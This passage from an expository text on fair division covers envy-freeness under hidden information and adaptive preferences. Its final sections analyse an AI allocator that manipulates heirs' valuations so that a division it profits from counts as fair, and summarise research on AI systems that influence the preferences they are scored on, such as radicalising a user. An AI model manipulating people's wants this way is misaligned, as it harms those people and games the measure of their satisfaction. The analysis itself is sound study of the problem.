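2. From her report, the procedure predicts which pile Ben would take under every possible cut, and looks for the cut that leaves Ana the most. If no cut gives her more than her maximin share, the procedure uses one that secures her that share whichever pile is left.
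3. Ben reports his signal and his guess of Ana's, and gets the pile that is worth more according to his report.

Ana and Ben are in equilibrium when both report their own signals truthfully and guess each other's correctly. Ben cannot affect the cut, so he does best by getting the better pile. Ana cannot gain by misreporting, because Ben will still take the pile that is really better, and the procedure has already searched all the cuts on that assumption. At this equilibrium, Ben does not envy Ana by the true values, and Ana gets at least her maximin share. She may envy Ben, but removing any single item from his pile would eliminate her envy. This standard, called *EFX* (envy-freeness up to any good), is stricter than EF1.

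With three or more people, each person reports everyone's signals. If at most one person's report differs from the rest, the allocator applies any fair algorithm to the agreed signals. A single dissenter cannot change the allocation, so everyone telling the truth is an equilibrium, and so is everyone reporting the same falsehood.

No procedure that always has an equilibrium can ensure that every equilibrium is EF1 by the true values. Birmpas and colleagues prove this by contradiction, and their argument can be shown with the four paintings. Suppose some procedure did meet both conditions. If all four paintings are worth 1, an EF1 division gives each heir two, so some set of reports is an equilibrium in which Ana gets two particular paintings. Now suppose that only those two are worth anything, and that both heirs report exactly as before. Ana already has everything of value, so she cannot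 gain by changing her report. Ben judges the paintings by Ana's report, which has not changed, so he sees no reason to change his own. The reports are therefore still an equilibrium. But it is not EF1, because Ben has nothing of value and Ana would have more than he does even without one of her paintings.

The proof uses only items worth 0 or 1. For such items, a truthful procedure can achieve EF1 when no one's values depend on other people's information, so that dependence makes the difference. For items with other values, Birmpas and colleagues draw a similar contrast with round-robin for any number of people, but since the 2026 correction, the contrast with round-robin holds only for two people.

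The good equilibrium is also hard for Ben to reach, because he has to guess an appraisal he has never seen. Birmpas and colleagues acknowledge that equilibria of this form may be unappealing in practice. Ben would do better to get his own appraisal.

### Not knowing what the others received

People can also know exactly what the goods are worth but not who got them. This doesn't affect proportionality, which they can check from their own share and the total, but it can affect envy, which depends on what they think other people have.

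Hiding the shares can make a difference among three people but not between two heirs, since each heir can work out the other's share from their own. Gia, the person in the earlier example whose share was proportional but not envy-free, values her own good at 10, another person's two goods at 6 each, and the third person's good at 8.

In 2018, Haris Aziz and colleagues proposed *epistemic envy-freeness* for cases like this. As Amanatidis and colleagues explain in their survey, a person is satisfied if the goods she cannot see could be divided among the others in a way that leaves her without envy. Gia fails even this test. The other goods are worth 20 to her, but no split gives each of the others exactly 10, so one of them must have more than she does. If the last good were worth 4 instead of 8, she would pass, because she could imagine the other two holding goods worth 10 and 6, although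 one of them really held goods worth 12.

Hosseini, Sikdar and colleagues (2019) point out in *Fair Division through Information Withholding* that each person may imagine a different distribution, and that all of these distributions may be far from the real one. As with the agreement over the bridge, everyone is content but their reasons need not be compatible.

Epistemic standards are easier to meet. *Epistemic EFX Allocations Exist for Monotone Valuations* (2024) shows that epistemic EFX allocations always exist, even without additivity, provided that extra goods never make a bundle worth less. Whether ordinary EFX allocations always exist was an open problem when Amanatidis and colleagues wrote their survey. *Maximin-Aware Allocations of Indivisible Goods* (2019) proposes a guarantee that, however the remaining goods are divided, somebody else has a share worth no more to you than your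 own. A proportional share is enough, because if you have at least 1/n of the total, the others cannot all have more than you.

Hosseini, Sikdar and colleagues take a different approach, in which everyone sees the real division except for a few hidden goods. A division is *envy-free up to k hidden goods* if there is a set S of at most k goods such that, for every pair i and j,

vᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(Aⱼ without the goods in S).

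When some goods are hidden, people count the hidden goods in their own share but not those in anyone else's. With n people, there is always a division that is free of envy once n − 1 goods are hidden. In round-robin, hiding a person's first pick removes any envy toward them, so it is enough to hide the first pick of everyone except the last person in the order. Hiding fewer goods does not always work. If n people want the same n − 1 goods equally, at least one person gets nothing and envies anyone with a visible good. Finding a division that needs the fewest hidden goods is computationally hard, even when everyone has the same valuation. In simulations with 5 to 10 people and up to 20 goods, hiding three goods was enough even where envy-free divisions were unlikely to exist.

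This definition assumes that people treat a good they can't see as if nobody had it. Chen and Shah, in *Ignorance is Often Bliss*, assume instead that people make a reasonable guess. Each person sees only her own share and estimates the others' from what she knows about the procedure and about other people's tastes. She has *Bayesian envy* towards someone if she expects that person's share to be worth more to her than her own. If she has no reason to distinguish between the others, each hidden good is equally likely to have gone to any of them. She then expects each of the n − 1 others to have

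(vᵢ(M) − vᵢ(Aᵢ)) / (n − 1),

which is no more than vᵢ(Aᵢ) exactly when vᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(M)/n. Under these beliefs, having no Bayesian envy is the same as having a proportional share.

The four ways of judging envy give different verdicts on Gia's unchanged share of 10:

| What Gia knows and how she reasons | What she thinks the others have | Does she envy anyone? |
|---|---|---|
| She sees the whole division | 12 and 8 | Yes |
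| She sees only her share and looks for any split without envy | No such split exists | Yes |
| She sees only her share and treats the others alike | 10 each on average | No |
| The allocator hides a good worth 6, and she ignores it | 6 and 8 | No |

Ignorance can also increase envy. In an example from Chen and Shah, Alice, Bob and Charlie divide a house, a car and a painting. If Alice wants only the house and doesn't get it, she envies one person when she can see the division. When she can't, each of the others has an even chance of owning the house, so she envies both. Ignorance instead removes her envy if she values the house at $100,000, the painting at $75,000 and the car at nothing, and receives the painting. She envies the owner of the house when she can see the division. When she can't, the expected value to her of each other person's share is $50,000, so she envies neither.

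Chen and Shah defined eight measures of total envy. Under the beliefs described above, hiding the division never increases envy on six of them, whatever the valuations and the division. The other two count how many people each person envies, and hiding the division can raise or lower them. In simulations, average envy fell on all eight measures. In real cases from Spliddit, it fell clearly on six and sometimes rose slightly on the other two.

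### If the allocator decides what people see

If an allocator may hide goods to prevent envy, it can make any division count as envy-free by hiding all of them. This standard is meaningful only if few goods are hidden, and even then hiding them does not improve anyone's share.

Hiding goods does seem to work on people. In *Hide, Not Seek*, Hosseini, Kavner and colleagues (2022) recruited 360 participants online to play pirates whose captain had divided some treasure. In each of twelve questions, participants saw what every item was worth to them and could keep their own share or swap it for another pirate's. One group of 120 saw divisions with up to two hidden goods and was told that missing items were either held by another pirate or lost at sea. The other two groups saw everything, in divisions that met EF1 or a stricter version of it. Participants could earn a bonus if they collected enough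 value.

The group with hidden goods swapped least often, even on questions where swapping would have paid more. They also took longer and found the questions harder. The researchers conclude that people perceive divisions with hidden goods as fairer. But keeping a share when swapping would have earned more money is a mistake, so the experiment partly measured how far missing information leads people to accept less. In Project Deal, an experiment in which AI agents bargained on people's behalf, people with worse deals did not notice that their deals were worse.

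Whether hiding information removes unfairness or only conceals it depends on the purpose of envy-freeness. If the aim is to spare people a painful feeling, hiding can succeed, and Chen and Shah add that it protects everyone's privacy. But if the aim is to give people shares that compare well with the others, Gia's position is the same in every row of the table. Full envy-freeness would still hold if the allocator published everything, but epistemic envy-freeness and envy-freeness up to hidden goods might not. Chen and Shah note that keeping the division of an estate secret could be legally difficult because heirs have the right to a copy of the will.

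People can tell whether their share is proportional without knowing what others received, but they need to know what there was to divide and what it was worth. If the allocator leaves the painting off the list, or describes it as a copy, Ben will calculate half of the wrong total. The same thing happens if the allocator knows a relevant fact but doesn't mention it. Persuasion can change valuations even more.

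### Informing people or overriding their valuations

Suppose the allocator learns who the artist is before dividing the four heirlooms. It could tell Ben and ask for his values again, or say nothing and use the values it thinks he would have if he knew.

If the allocator gives Ben the information, Ben can decide for himself whether to change his valuation. He may raise the painting to 50, or leave it at 15 because he has never liked it. Either way, he can check his share against values that he recognises as his own. The allocator cannot always tell people, because the information may be confidential or somebody may benefit from withholding it. In the example of the four paintings, Ana gets both valuable ones only as long as Ben does not know which they are.

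An allocator that overrides Ben's valuation has to know which part of it is taste and which part is belief, and it can't tell from the 15 points. Ben could think there is a one in five chance that the artist is famous and value the painting at 50 if so, or he could equally be sure that the artist is famous and not care.

A wrong guess about Ben's tastes can leave him with much less than a fair share. If the allocator assumes the informed values of 10, 20, 50 and 20, it can give Ben the painting alone and Ana everything else. By the assumed values, each share is worth 50 to Ben, and Ana values her own share at 80, so the division is envy-free. By the values Ben actually holds, his share is worth 15 and Ana's is worth 85. Telling him who made the painting could persuade him that the division is fair, but not if he doesn't care who made it.

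The allocator can sometimes avoid choosing between Ben's current and informed valuations by requiring a division to be envy-free under both. Giving Ben the painting and the tools passes, since he prefers them by 55 to 45 now and would prefer them by 70 to 30 if he knew about the artist. When no division is envy-free under both, Ben has to learn about the artist before anyone can say which valuation is his.

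## When people have adapted their wants to what they could get

An expert can correct Ben's belief about the painting but not his tastes. Sometimes, though, a person's tastes are shaped by the fact that they could never have had the thing in question. In the fable usually used to illustrate this, a fox cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Jon Elster built on the fable in *Sour Grapes* (2016), first published in 1983, where he coined the term *adaptive preferences* for preferences that people form or change because the better options were out of reach.

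In *Sour Grapes*, Elster criticizes utilitarianism, which judges an arrangement by how well it satisfies people's wants. By that standard alone, the fox loses nothing if he is kept from the grapes, since he thinks they are sour. But he thinks so only because he cannot have them, so his opinion can hardly justify keeping them from him. The same circularity can arise in fair division, where a division that gives the grapes to someone else is envy-free for the fox because he thinks they are sour.

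Begon's *Disability, Rationality, and Justice* quotes the economist Amartya Sen's examples of beggars, housewives under their husbands' control and people long out of work, who learn to enjoy small comforts and stifle their misery because they have to carry on. Another standard case, reported by the philosopher Serene Khader, is that of women in some conservative communities who eat too little so that their husbands and sons can have more than they need, and who prefer it that way.

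### What the guarantee is worth to Ana

Suppose Ana's family always kept the car for its sons and brought her up to think that it was not for her. She now values it at 30, but without that rule she would have valued it at 60.

| Ana's valuation | Piano | Car | Painting | Tools | Her share (piano, painting) | Ben's share (car, tools) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one she holds | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 60 | 40 |
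| Without the family's rule | 15 | 60 | 15 | 10 | 30 | 70 |

Ana envies nobody under the valuation she holds, but under the other one the division is neither envy-free nor proportional for her. It is still EF1, because removing the car from Ben's share would leave it worth only 10 to her, but the car is the item her family kept from her.

Ana has reported her valuation honestly and is not wrong about any fact. A true valuation is the one a person holds, whatever its causes, so the procedure has given her everything it guarantees.

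Whether she gets the car depends partly on who happens to divide the items. If she divides them into two piles she values equally, Ben takes the piano and the tools, and she keeps the car and the painting. That share would have been worth 75 to her without the rule. If Ben divides and knows what she wants, he can offer her a choice between the piano with the painting and the car with the tools. She takes the piano and the painting, and he keeps the car and the tools, which are worth 65 to him, the most he can get from any division.

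Some kinds of adaptation do not weaken the guarantee. If Ana had learned to want everything half as much, the same divisions would still count as fair, because the scale of her values makes no difference. A utilitarian allocator that compared her wants with Ben's would give more of the goods to him, but proportionality would still guarantee her at least half of the total value by her own valuation. The family's rule does harm because it changed how much she values the car relative to the other items.

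A learned limit is more damaging. Suppose Ana has come to feel that 30 points' worth of goods is all she could ever need, so she values no bundle above 30. Her valuation is then no longer additive. If she gets only the car, she values it at 30. She also values Ben's three items at 30 together, although their separate values add up to 70, so she does not envy him. All the items together are now worth 30 to her, so proportionality requires only 15, and the painting alone would be enough. A form on which everyone spreads 100 points over the items happens to protect her here, because she cannot enter the limit.

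### Other reasons for wanting the car less

Ana could value the car at 30 for many reasons, and only some of them involve adaptation. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, distinguishes adaptation from several other reasons that people often confuse with it. His main example is a teenager who would most like to be a composer, then a philosopher, then a lawyer. She finds out she lacks the talent for composing and chooses philosophy. If she still ranks composing first, her preferences have not changed, and she has taken her second choice. Her preference is adaptive only if she now ranks philosophy above composing and would do so even if she could become a great composer.

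Applied to the car, the useful question is whether Ana would want it if nothing stood in her way.

| Why Ana puts the car at 30 | Would she want it more if nothing stood in her way? |
|---|---|
| Learning: she drove it for a year and found that she dislikes driving | No |
| False belief: she wrongly thinks the engine is ruined | Yes, as soon as she finds out |
| Cost: her relatives would quarrel with her if she took it | Yes |
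| Resignation: she longs for it but never expects to get it, so she asks for little | Yes |
| Character planning: she set out to stop wanting what she could not have, and succeeded | No |
| Adaptation: she stopped wanting it without noticing why | No |

When a low valuation rests on a false belief, it needs the remedies for mistaken information, though a belief can itself be adaptive. Enoch points out that being unable to reach the grapes is no evidence that they are sour, so the fox's belief is closer to wishful thinking than to an ordinary error. If Ana is merely resigned to not getting the car, her report is false, because she still values the car at 60. The case is harder to classify when she reports a lower value because having the car would lead to quarrels with her relatives. If the quarrels are certain, 30 is an accurate value for the car as things stand, but her relatives have unjustly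 reduced what it is worth to her.

Elster strongly emphasized the difference between adaptation and deliberate *character planning*. The preface to the 2016 edition of *Sour Grapes* compares character planning to the Stoic or Buddhist practice of wanting to have desires that fit the world, which seems perfectly rational. The fox has no such aim, and a mechanism he is unaware of changes his desires.

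Awareness is probably too simple a dividing line. Begon notes that many of the people Sen describes know they are suffering and work hard to suppress it. It would be odd to find their contentment more reassuring because they achieved it deliberately. Begon also reports the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's complaint that Elster's account condemns too much. Most people give up their childhood ambitions without knowing quite why, and few would conclude that their adult careers are a mistake.

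Enoch instead thinks the irrationality lies in the teenager's reason for changing her mind. A good reason to prefer philosophy to music would be something about philosophy or music, but she changes her mind because wanting the impossible is painful. Enoch compares this to believing, for a large payment, that the number of stars is even, when the payment is no evidence that it is. Still, he thinks that adapting is often wise, and for people living under oppression it can be a way to survive. A preference formed for the wrong kind of reason may also be fully the person's own. So the irrationality, if there is any, doesn't justify an allocator in disregarding what Ana wants.

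### Dworkin's envy test and expensive tastes

Political philosophers have met the same problem in Ronald Dworkin's *equality of resources*, a theory that uses envy-freeness to test whether a whole society is just. *The Resources of Liberal Equality* (Clayton, 2000) reviews the theory, which requires that nobody prefer anyone else's bundle of wealth, land, work and material goods. Someone who chooses badly paid work helping others is not worse off than a banker if she does not prefer the banker's work and income taken together. Dworkin wanted shares to reflect people's ambitions but not their circumstances.

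The test is paired with an auction in which everyone starts with the same amount of money. Suppose Ana and Ben have 100 tokens each, and prices settle at 60 for the piano, 45 for the car, 40 for the painting and 55 for the tools. Ana spends all her tokens on the piano and the painting, and Ben spends all of his on the car and the tools. Ana would rather have the piano and the car, but they cost 105. Neither envies the other, because each could have bought the other's share for the same 100 tokens and chose not to. With indivisible goods, such prices do not always exist. If Ana and Ben both wanted only the piano, for example, both would try to buy it at any price up to 100 tokens, and neither could buy it at a higher price.

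Without the rule, Ana would have valued the car enough to want it at 45, as Ben does, and the auction price would have had to rise. So Ben gets the car cheaply partly because Ana's family taught her not to want it.

Most of the argument over Dworkin's test concerned people with the opposite problem, expensive tastes. Dworkin imagines Louis, who has cultivated tastes so expensive that he gets less enjoyment than others from the same resources. Equalizing welfare would mean taking resources from the others to make up the difference. Dworkin finds this unjust, and under the envy test Louis has no claim, since he prefers no one else's bundle to his own.

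The philosopher G. A. Cohen disagreed with Dworkin about which disadvantages people should be compensated for. Paul loves photography, which is expensive, while Fred is happy fishing, which is cheap. Unlike Louis, Paul never chose his taste. Cohen thinks that Paul is the victim of bad luck and that justice requires others to compensate him. In his view, compensation depends on whether people can be held responsible for their disadvantage, which can be a shortage of welfare as well as of resources.

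Clayton sets out two answers from Dworkin. The first is that nobody's tastes are entirely chosen. Louis cultivated his because of some deeper conviction that he did not choose, so if unchosen tastes deserve compensation, his do too, and Cohen's position amounts to equal welfare for everyone. The second and more important answer is that it doesn't matter whether people chose their tastes. People take responsibility for tastes that express their convictions about how to live, and it would be bizarre for someone to ask for compensation because he had the misfortune to find Mozart more interesting than hip-hop. Dworkin makes an exception for tastes that people disown, such as that of a man who can't bear tap water but sees no sense in his aversion and wishes he could be rid of it.

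Clayton has each person make the comparison from their own point of view. Paul is worse off than Fred because of his taste only if he would rather have Fred's taste. If Paul thinks a life of photography is better than a life of fishing, he cannot honestly claim to be worse off for loving photography. Clayton counts this as an advantage over any official list of what people need, because every such list will include things that some people do not value.

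This reasoning works well against Paul's claim, but it also leaves Ana without a claim. She is content with her tastes and would not swap them for those of a woman who loves cars, so by her own judgment she has lost nothing. Cohen's concern with welfare doesn't help her much either, because her adapted wants are easier to satisfy. Dworkin's division between ambition and circumstance doesn't clearly settle her case, since her circumstances produced her ambition.

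Dworkin does not count every preference. Clayton notes that people must have formed their convictions in an appropriate way, and refers to Dworkin's principle of authenticity. So a person's actual judgement does not always settle whether she is worse off. Arnsperger (1997), in *Reformulating Equality of Resources*, contends that economists misread Dworkin's criterion, largely because Dworkin was imprecise. He argues that the criterion needs restating, including which preferences the envy test should use.

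### Disadvantage without envy

Upbringing can keep people from envying others who are better off. *System justification theory*, from psychology, offers another explanation. It holds that people are inclined to see the social order they live in as legitimate, as well as to defend themselves and their own group. Miller and Kanich (2022) use the theory in a conference poster, *Where is Envy Freeness fair?*, to challenge the assumption that envy and unfairness go together. They counted the papers on fair division at a leading conference on economics and computation between 2018 and 2021 and found that more than half dealt with envy-freeness or a related standard.

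Miller and Kanich use the debate over billionaires as an example. Some conservatives mildly envy billionaires but think their wealth is fair, while some liberals feel no envy but think it unfair. They also mention experiments in which participants judged capitalism and caste systems more legitimate after being told that the systems had existed for a long time. Miller and Kanich conclude that envy-freeness is best suited to small, local divisions, where people think less about the wider system.

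The poster reports no experiment of its own, and it does not claim that disadvantaged people feel no envy. That claim is plausible, though, because people at the bottom of an old hierarchy who accept it as legitimate may stop comparing themselves with those at the top. This may happen even in a family as small as Ana's, since its rule about the car may be generations old.

The billionaire example is weaker than it looks, because envy in the formal sense means preferring someone else's share to your own, whether or not you resent them. A liberal who does not resent billionaires would probably still prefer a billion dollars to her savings, and so counts as envious. Likewise, Ana may think it right that Ben should have the car and yet take it if offered. Her valuation would then be 60, which an allocator could discover by asking what each item was worth to her, but not by asking whether she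 minded Ben having the car.

Begon describes a similar case, in which a disabled person decides against university because the universities on offer are inaccessible and unwelcoming, but would like to go to an accessible one. The decision is misleading evidence of what justice requires, though the underlying preference is not. An allocator that infers people's wants only from their choices would miss that preference.

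### The case for taking adapted wants at face value

To correct Ana's valuation, we need to know what to correct it to, and the figures of 15, 60, 15 and 10 were made up for the example. Enoch concedes that presumably none of our preferences are entirely self-created. Without the family's rule, some other upbringing would have shaped Ana's tastes. In a family of musicians she might have valued the piano at 70 and each of the other items at 10, and then her present share would be worth 80 to her. No fact about Ana determines which valuation she would have had without the rule.

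Attempts to correct people's wants also have a bad record. Begon describes research in which disabled people rate their lives no worse than other people do, and sometimes better. This finding surprised others so much that it became known as the "disability paradox". Many disabled people refuse cures and insist that their lives are not inherently worse. If an allocator treats this as sour grapes, nothing disabled people say about their lives can count against the assumption that disability is a tragedy. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes warns that carelessly diagnosing adaptation can entrench prejudices. Western feminists have met similar objections when they treated women in poorer countries as dupes whose preferences could be ignored.

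Correcting valuations for adaptation could give absurd results in a division of goods. Suppose a deaf heir values the piano at 5. An allocator decides that this low figure merely reflects her adaptation to deafness, raises it to 40 and gives her the piano as most of her share. Her share is generous by the corrected valuation but worth almost nothing by her own. Begon argues that even if hidden influences have led a deaf person to prefer a life without music, this need not be a matter of justice, so long as she has access to other kinds of aesthetic experience.

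It can also be argued that adaptation is never the real problem. Many of the standard examples may involve false beliefs, second choices or unjust burdens rather than adaptation. Enoch himself doubts that a woman who enters a polygamous marriage has adaptive preferences, since she may just prefer it to the life her community imposes on unmarried women. If so, the marriage is her best option, and taking it away would wrong her further. In the remaining cases, people make peace with what they cannot have, which is ordinary and often sensible. Begon adds that a woman may be as unreflective in not wanting genital cutting as in wanting it, but only wanting it arouses suspicion, so the suspicion cannot come from how she formed the preference.

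According to Begon, Khader objects that autonomy-based accounts of adaptive preferences assume, without evidence, that people with such preferences reflect on their behaviour less than everyone else. Begon replies that most people have some preferences whose real causes are hidden from them, and that diagnosing a preference as adaptive need not insult anybody.

Dropping the idea altogether also causes a problem, because if allocators take contentment at face value, mistreatment that nobody complains about will go unremedied. Begon's solution is to judge preferences by the purpose they are used for. A person's preferences can be a reliable guide to what is good for her now but a poor guide to what others owe her, or the reverse. On that view, Ana's 40, 30, 20 and 10 may be the right figures for choosing the items she will enjoy, but allocators cannot infer from them that her family treated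 her fairly.

Begon adopts a test from the philosopher Ben Colburn for identifying preferences that are a poor guide to a person's own good. A preference is suspect if its real cause could not go on explaining it once the person knew about that cause. Begon's example is a woman who gave up science because a sexist teacher subtly undermined her. She does not share his view of women, so she could not accept it as her reason. Someone could apply the test to Ana by reminding her of the family's rule. She may want to fill in the form again if she thinks the rule was nonsense, but she will confirm her 30 points if she believes that cars really are for men. Begon accepts that such a preference may be rational and may still mislead about what justice requires.

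### Enoch's test of injustice

Enoch understands an autonomous life as one that a person shapes by her own deep commitments, and he asks what makes some preferences fail to be hers in this sense. His own proposal does not need a baseline of perfectly unadapted preferences.

Enoch rejects two common accounts of what makes a preference someone's own. The first is that a preference is someone's own if she endorses it on reflection and wants to have it. But the woman who starves herself for her husband may endorse her preference wholeheartedly, and he takes this as a sign of how deep the oppression goes. The second is that a preference is not someone's own if its content is bad enough. But a woman could make the same sacrifice out of love, in a society that did not expect it of her, and the preference would then be hers. On either account, nothing is wrong in Ana's case, because she endorses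 her tastes and there is nothing bad about liking a piano more than a car.

Enoch's test is whether injustice shaped the preference. The starving woman got her preference from a society that routinely violates her rights. The fox suffered no injustice, so his preference is still his own, however foolish his change of mind. It would not be his own if the grapes had belonged to him and Aesop had stolen them.

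This gives different verdicts on different versions of Ana's story, even though the figures on her form are the same in each. If her family had a car that its sons could use and taught its daughters to do without, her low value for the car is not fully autonomous. If the family had no car when she was growing up and nobody learned to want one, her low value is autonomous. If she belongs to a community that avoids cars for religious reasons and applies the rule equally to everyone, people will disagree about whether the community wronged her, and so about whether the 30 points reflect an autonomous preference.

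The test normally applies only when the injustice was done to the person herself. The same rule may have taught Ben that cars were for him, but it did not wrong him, so his value for the car stands while Ana's is in doubt. Autonomy is also a matter of degree, depending on how serious the injustice was and how much it contributed to the preference. And the injustice must shape the preference in the right way. Enoch imagines a person held captive for years in a room with a piano, who still loves playing after his release. The kidnapping was unjust, but his love of the piano is still autonomous. Enoch admits that he cannot say exactly what distinguishes such cases and relies on our recognising them.

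Ana may resemble the captive. Perhaps she took up the piano because she was at home while her brothers were out driving. Then her 40 points for the piano can be accepted, and only her value for the car is in doubt, so the missing baseline is less of an obstacle. If the piano, painting and tools stay at 40, 20 and 10, her share is worth 60 to her, and Ben's is worth 10 plus the value of the car. She would envy him only if the car were worth more than 50 to her. Nobody has to reconstruct her whole upbringing to ask whether she would have wanted the car clearly more than the piano if the rule hadn't existed. The test for injustice helps identify which figure to doubt but doesn't provide a replacement.

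A more basic difficulty is that the test depends on a theory of justice, and envy-freeness appealed to people partly because it did not need one. Enoch answers that we can recognize clear cases of injustice without a complete theory. He grants that on a demanding theory very many preferences will be less than fully autonomous, but he thinks this is a sad fact about politics, and perhaps the human condition, rather than a fault in his account. He may be right philosophically, but an allocator would then have reason to doubt a large share of the valuations it receives.

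Enoch does not conclude that anyone may overrule Ana. If a preference is not autonomous, there is one less reason to respect it, but that is not a reason to interfere. Interference often fails or does damage, and outsiders are bad at telling adaptation from a sensible choice among poor options. Enoch also distinguishes living by one's own commitments from *sovereignty*, which is having the last word on one's own affairs. Ana's upbringing may have compromised the first, but replacing her figures without asking would still violate her sovereignty. Enoch suggests that a preference may also become hers later if she understands how the injustice shaped it and endorses it, provided that the endorsement does not come from the same injustice.

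Sometimes an allocator can avoid relying on the doubtful figure. If Ana gets the piano and the car, her share is worth 70 by the valuation she holds, 75 by the one she would have had without the rule, and 80 by the one she would have had if she had grown up among musicians. Ben gets the painting and the tools, worth 55 to him, so he envies nobody. But he gets 10 points less than in the division that gives him the car, and he may object that he never taught Ana anything. For Enoch, the standing of Ana's preference does not depend on whether Ben or someone else wronged her. Neither envy-freeness nor Enoch's test settles whether Ben should bear a loss because of that wrong.

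## When the AI that divides the goods also influences what people want

Ana's family shaped her wants years before there was an inheritance to divide, but an AI system that divides the goods may be talking to her during the division itself. It describes the items, answers her questions and asks what she would like, and any of this can change her valuation, by design or as a side effect. The system can therefore reach an envy-free division either by finding shares that suit people's existing valuations or by changing those valuations to fit a given division.

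### Valuations to fit any division

If an allocation gives everyone something, some set of valuations makes it envy-free. This result is our own, although its proof is so short that others may well have noticed it.

To prove it, let each person i spread 100 points over the goods in their own share Aᵢ and value every other good at 0. Then, for every other person j,

vᵢ(Aᵢ) = 100 ≥ 0 = vᵢ(Aⱼ).

Nobody envies anybody. Each share is also worth the whole total to the person who holds it, so the division is proportional as well.

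The condition about people who receive nothing is needed because each person's points must add up to 100. Someone with no goods values her share at 0 but still has 100 points to place, so if the allocator has handed out everything, someone else holds an item she wants, and she envies that person. If the total were not fixed, she could come to want nothing at all and would then envy no one.

When the valuations are fixed, envy-freeness rules out thirteen of the sixteen ways to divide the four heirlooms between Ana and Ben. If the allocator can choose the valuations, envy-freeness rules out only the two divisions that give everything to one heir. But the proof shows only that suitable valuations exist, and Ana's actual valuations may be very different.

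### The cost of a shift

The allocator does not need valuations as extreme as those in the proof. Take two people whose values add up to 100, and suppose Ana's share is worth x to her, with x below 50. Ben's share is then worth 100 − x to her. Each point she moves from his items to hers raises her share by 1 and lowers his by 1, so after moving d points she no longer envies him if

x + d ≥ 100 − x − d, which means d ≥ 50 − x.

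If Ana gets only the tools, x is 10 and the allocator has to move 40 points. She might end up valuing the piano at 20, the car at 20, the painting at 10 and the tools at 50. If she gets only the piano, the allocator needs to move just 10 points.

With more people, the allocator only needs to move a person's points from the shares she envies to her own. Gia valued her own good at 10 and another person's two goods at 12, so moving one point would make both shares worth 11 to her and end her envy of that person.

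Even small shifts in the heirs' valuations give the allocator considerably more envy-free divisions to choose from. The table shows how many of the sixteen divisions of the inheritance the allocator can make envy-free if it can shift each heir's valuations by up to a given number of points.

| Largest shift for each heir | Divisions the allocator can make envy-free |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 3 |
| 10 points | 6 |
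| 20 points | 9 |
| 30 points | 12 |
| 40 points | 14 |

The allocator's incentive to change Ana's mind instead of improving her share depends on what a better share would cost it. Suppose the firm that runs the AI system earns £200 in commission on each item that goes to Ben, because he will sell his items through the firm and Ana will keep hers. Under the heirs' current valuations, every envy-free division gives each of them two items, so the firm earns £400. If it gives Ana only the piano and persuades her to move 10 points, it earns £600. The extra £200 makes influence worthwhile if it costs the firm less than £20 a point. Giving her only the tools would also earn £600 but require a shift four times as large, so the firm has no reason to do that.

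More generally, let k be the cost of moving one point and G what the allocator would lose by giving Ana a share she already values at 50 or more. Influencing Ana costs less than giving her such a share when k(50 − x) is less than G. If the firm wanted only for Ben to get the piano, it could give Ana the car and the painting, which she values at exactly 50, without persuading anyone.

A human agent who wants to change Ana's mind has to spend time on it. An AI system that is already talking to her can send another message with almost no effort, so k may be close to zero. The value of k may also differ between people. If Ana is easier to persuade than Ben, the allocator does best by influencing her, and she ends up with the worse share while envying nobody.

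### When the AI's actions change what it is scored on

The firm in the example influences Ana for money, but an AI system whose only aim is to satisfy people can also influence what they want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows how this happens by extending the Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that acts repeatedly and collects a reward at each step. The paper replaces the model's fixed reward function with one that depends on the person's *cognitive state*, which covers everything that affects their judgement, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's actions can change that state.

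In the paper's main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Showing him the theories turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he goes back to normal if the system stops.

| | The AI leaves Bob alone | The AI shows him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's score in his natural state | 10 | −100 |
| Bob's score as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

No way of treating Bob is best by both rows, so to call any behaviour optimal, the designer has to choose whose judgement counts.

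One option is to score each step by what Bob thinks at that step, which Carroll and colleagues call *real-time reward*. Over two steps, leaving him alone scores 20 and influencing him scores −100 + 100 = 0. Over three steps, leaving him alone scores 30 and influencing him scores 100. So a system that plans at least three steps ahead will turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, although he objects at the start. Recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time have roughly this kind of objective.

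Another choice is to score every step by Bob's first opinion, his *initial reward*. If he starts in his natural state, the system leaves him alone. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system first measures his preferences, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories, and will draw him back if he ever recovers. Carroll and colleagues call this *lock-in*. Scoring by the initial opinion can also still give the system an incentive to change people. In an example they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he will hate the life once he has it. A system that serves his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though each step scores −10 by his new opinion.

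Planning over a shorter period does not solve the problem either. It rules out influence that takes many steps or brings a late reward, but some influence, such as clickbait, brings an immediate reward and does its damage later. Only a system that plans further ahead would avoid that kind.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The others include scoring everything by the person's final opinion, scoring by the opinions they would have had without the AI, and allowing only policies that the person would rate at least as highly as doing nothing under every opinion they could come to hold. Each of the eight either leads to undesirable influence in some example or is so cautious that it often allows only doing nothing. The examples are deliberately small, and they assume that the designer knows exactly how people's opinions will change. Carroll and colleagues reply that ignorance can't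 be the cause of the difficulty if it persists even with perfect knowledge.

### Which of Ana's valuations to test

The same choice arises in fair division, because envy-freeness is judged against a valuation and Ana may have several over time. Suppose the allocator gives her only the tools and persuades her to value them at 50. Some months later, most of the effect has worn off and she values them at 16.

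| Reference valuation | Her share (tools) | Ben's share (the rest) | Envy-free for Ana? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial: before the AI talked to her | 10 | 90 | No |
| Current: on the day of the division | 50 | 50 | Yes |
| Final: some months later | 16 | 84 | No |

The test by current valuation is the weakest, because the allocator can talk to Ana and change what she wants before it divides the goods. Repeating the test every month would not help much if the allocator keeps talking to her. She might be envious in the first month and content after that, like Bob after the first step.

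Testing by the final valuation catches the problem in the table only because the allocator stopped its persuasion before the test. If it had continued until the day of the test, the final figures would be 50 and 50. Carroll and colleagues call the final-valuation objective a carte blanche for influence, since only the last opinion counts and Ana's earlier objections are ignored. Under this objective, influencing Bob is the best choice even for a system that plans only one step ahead.

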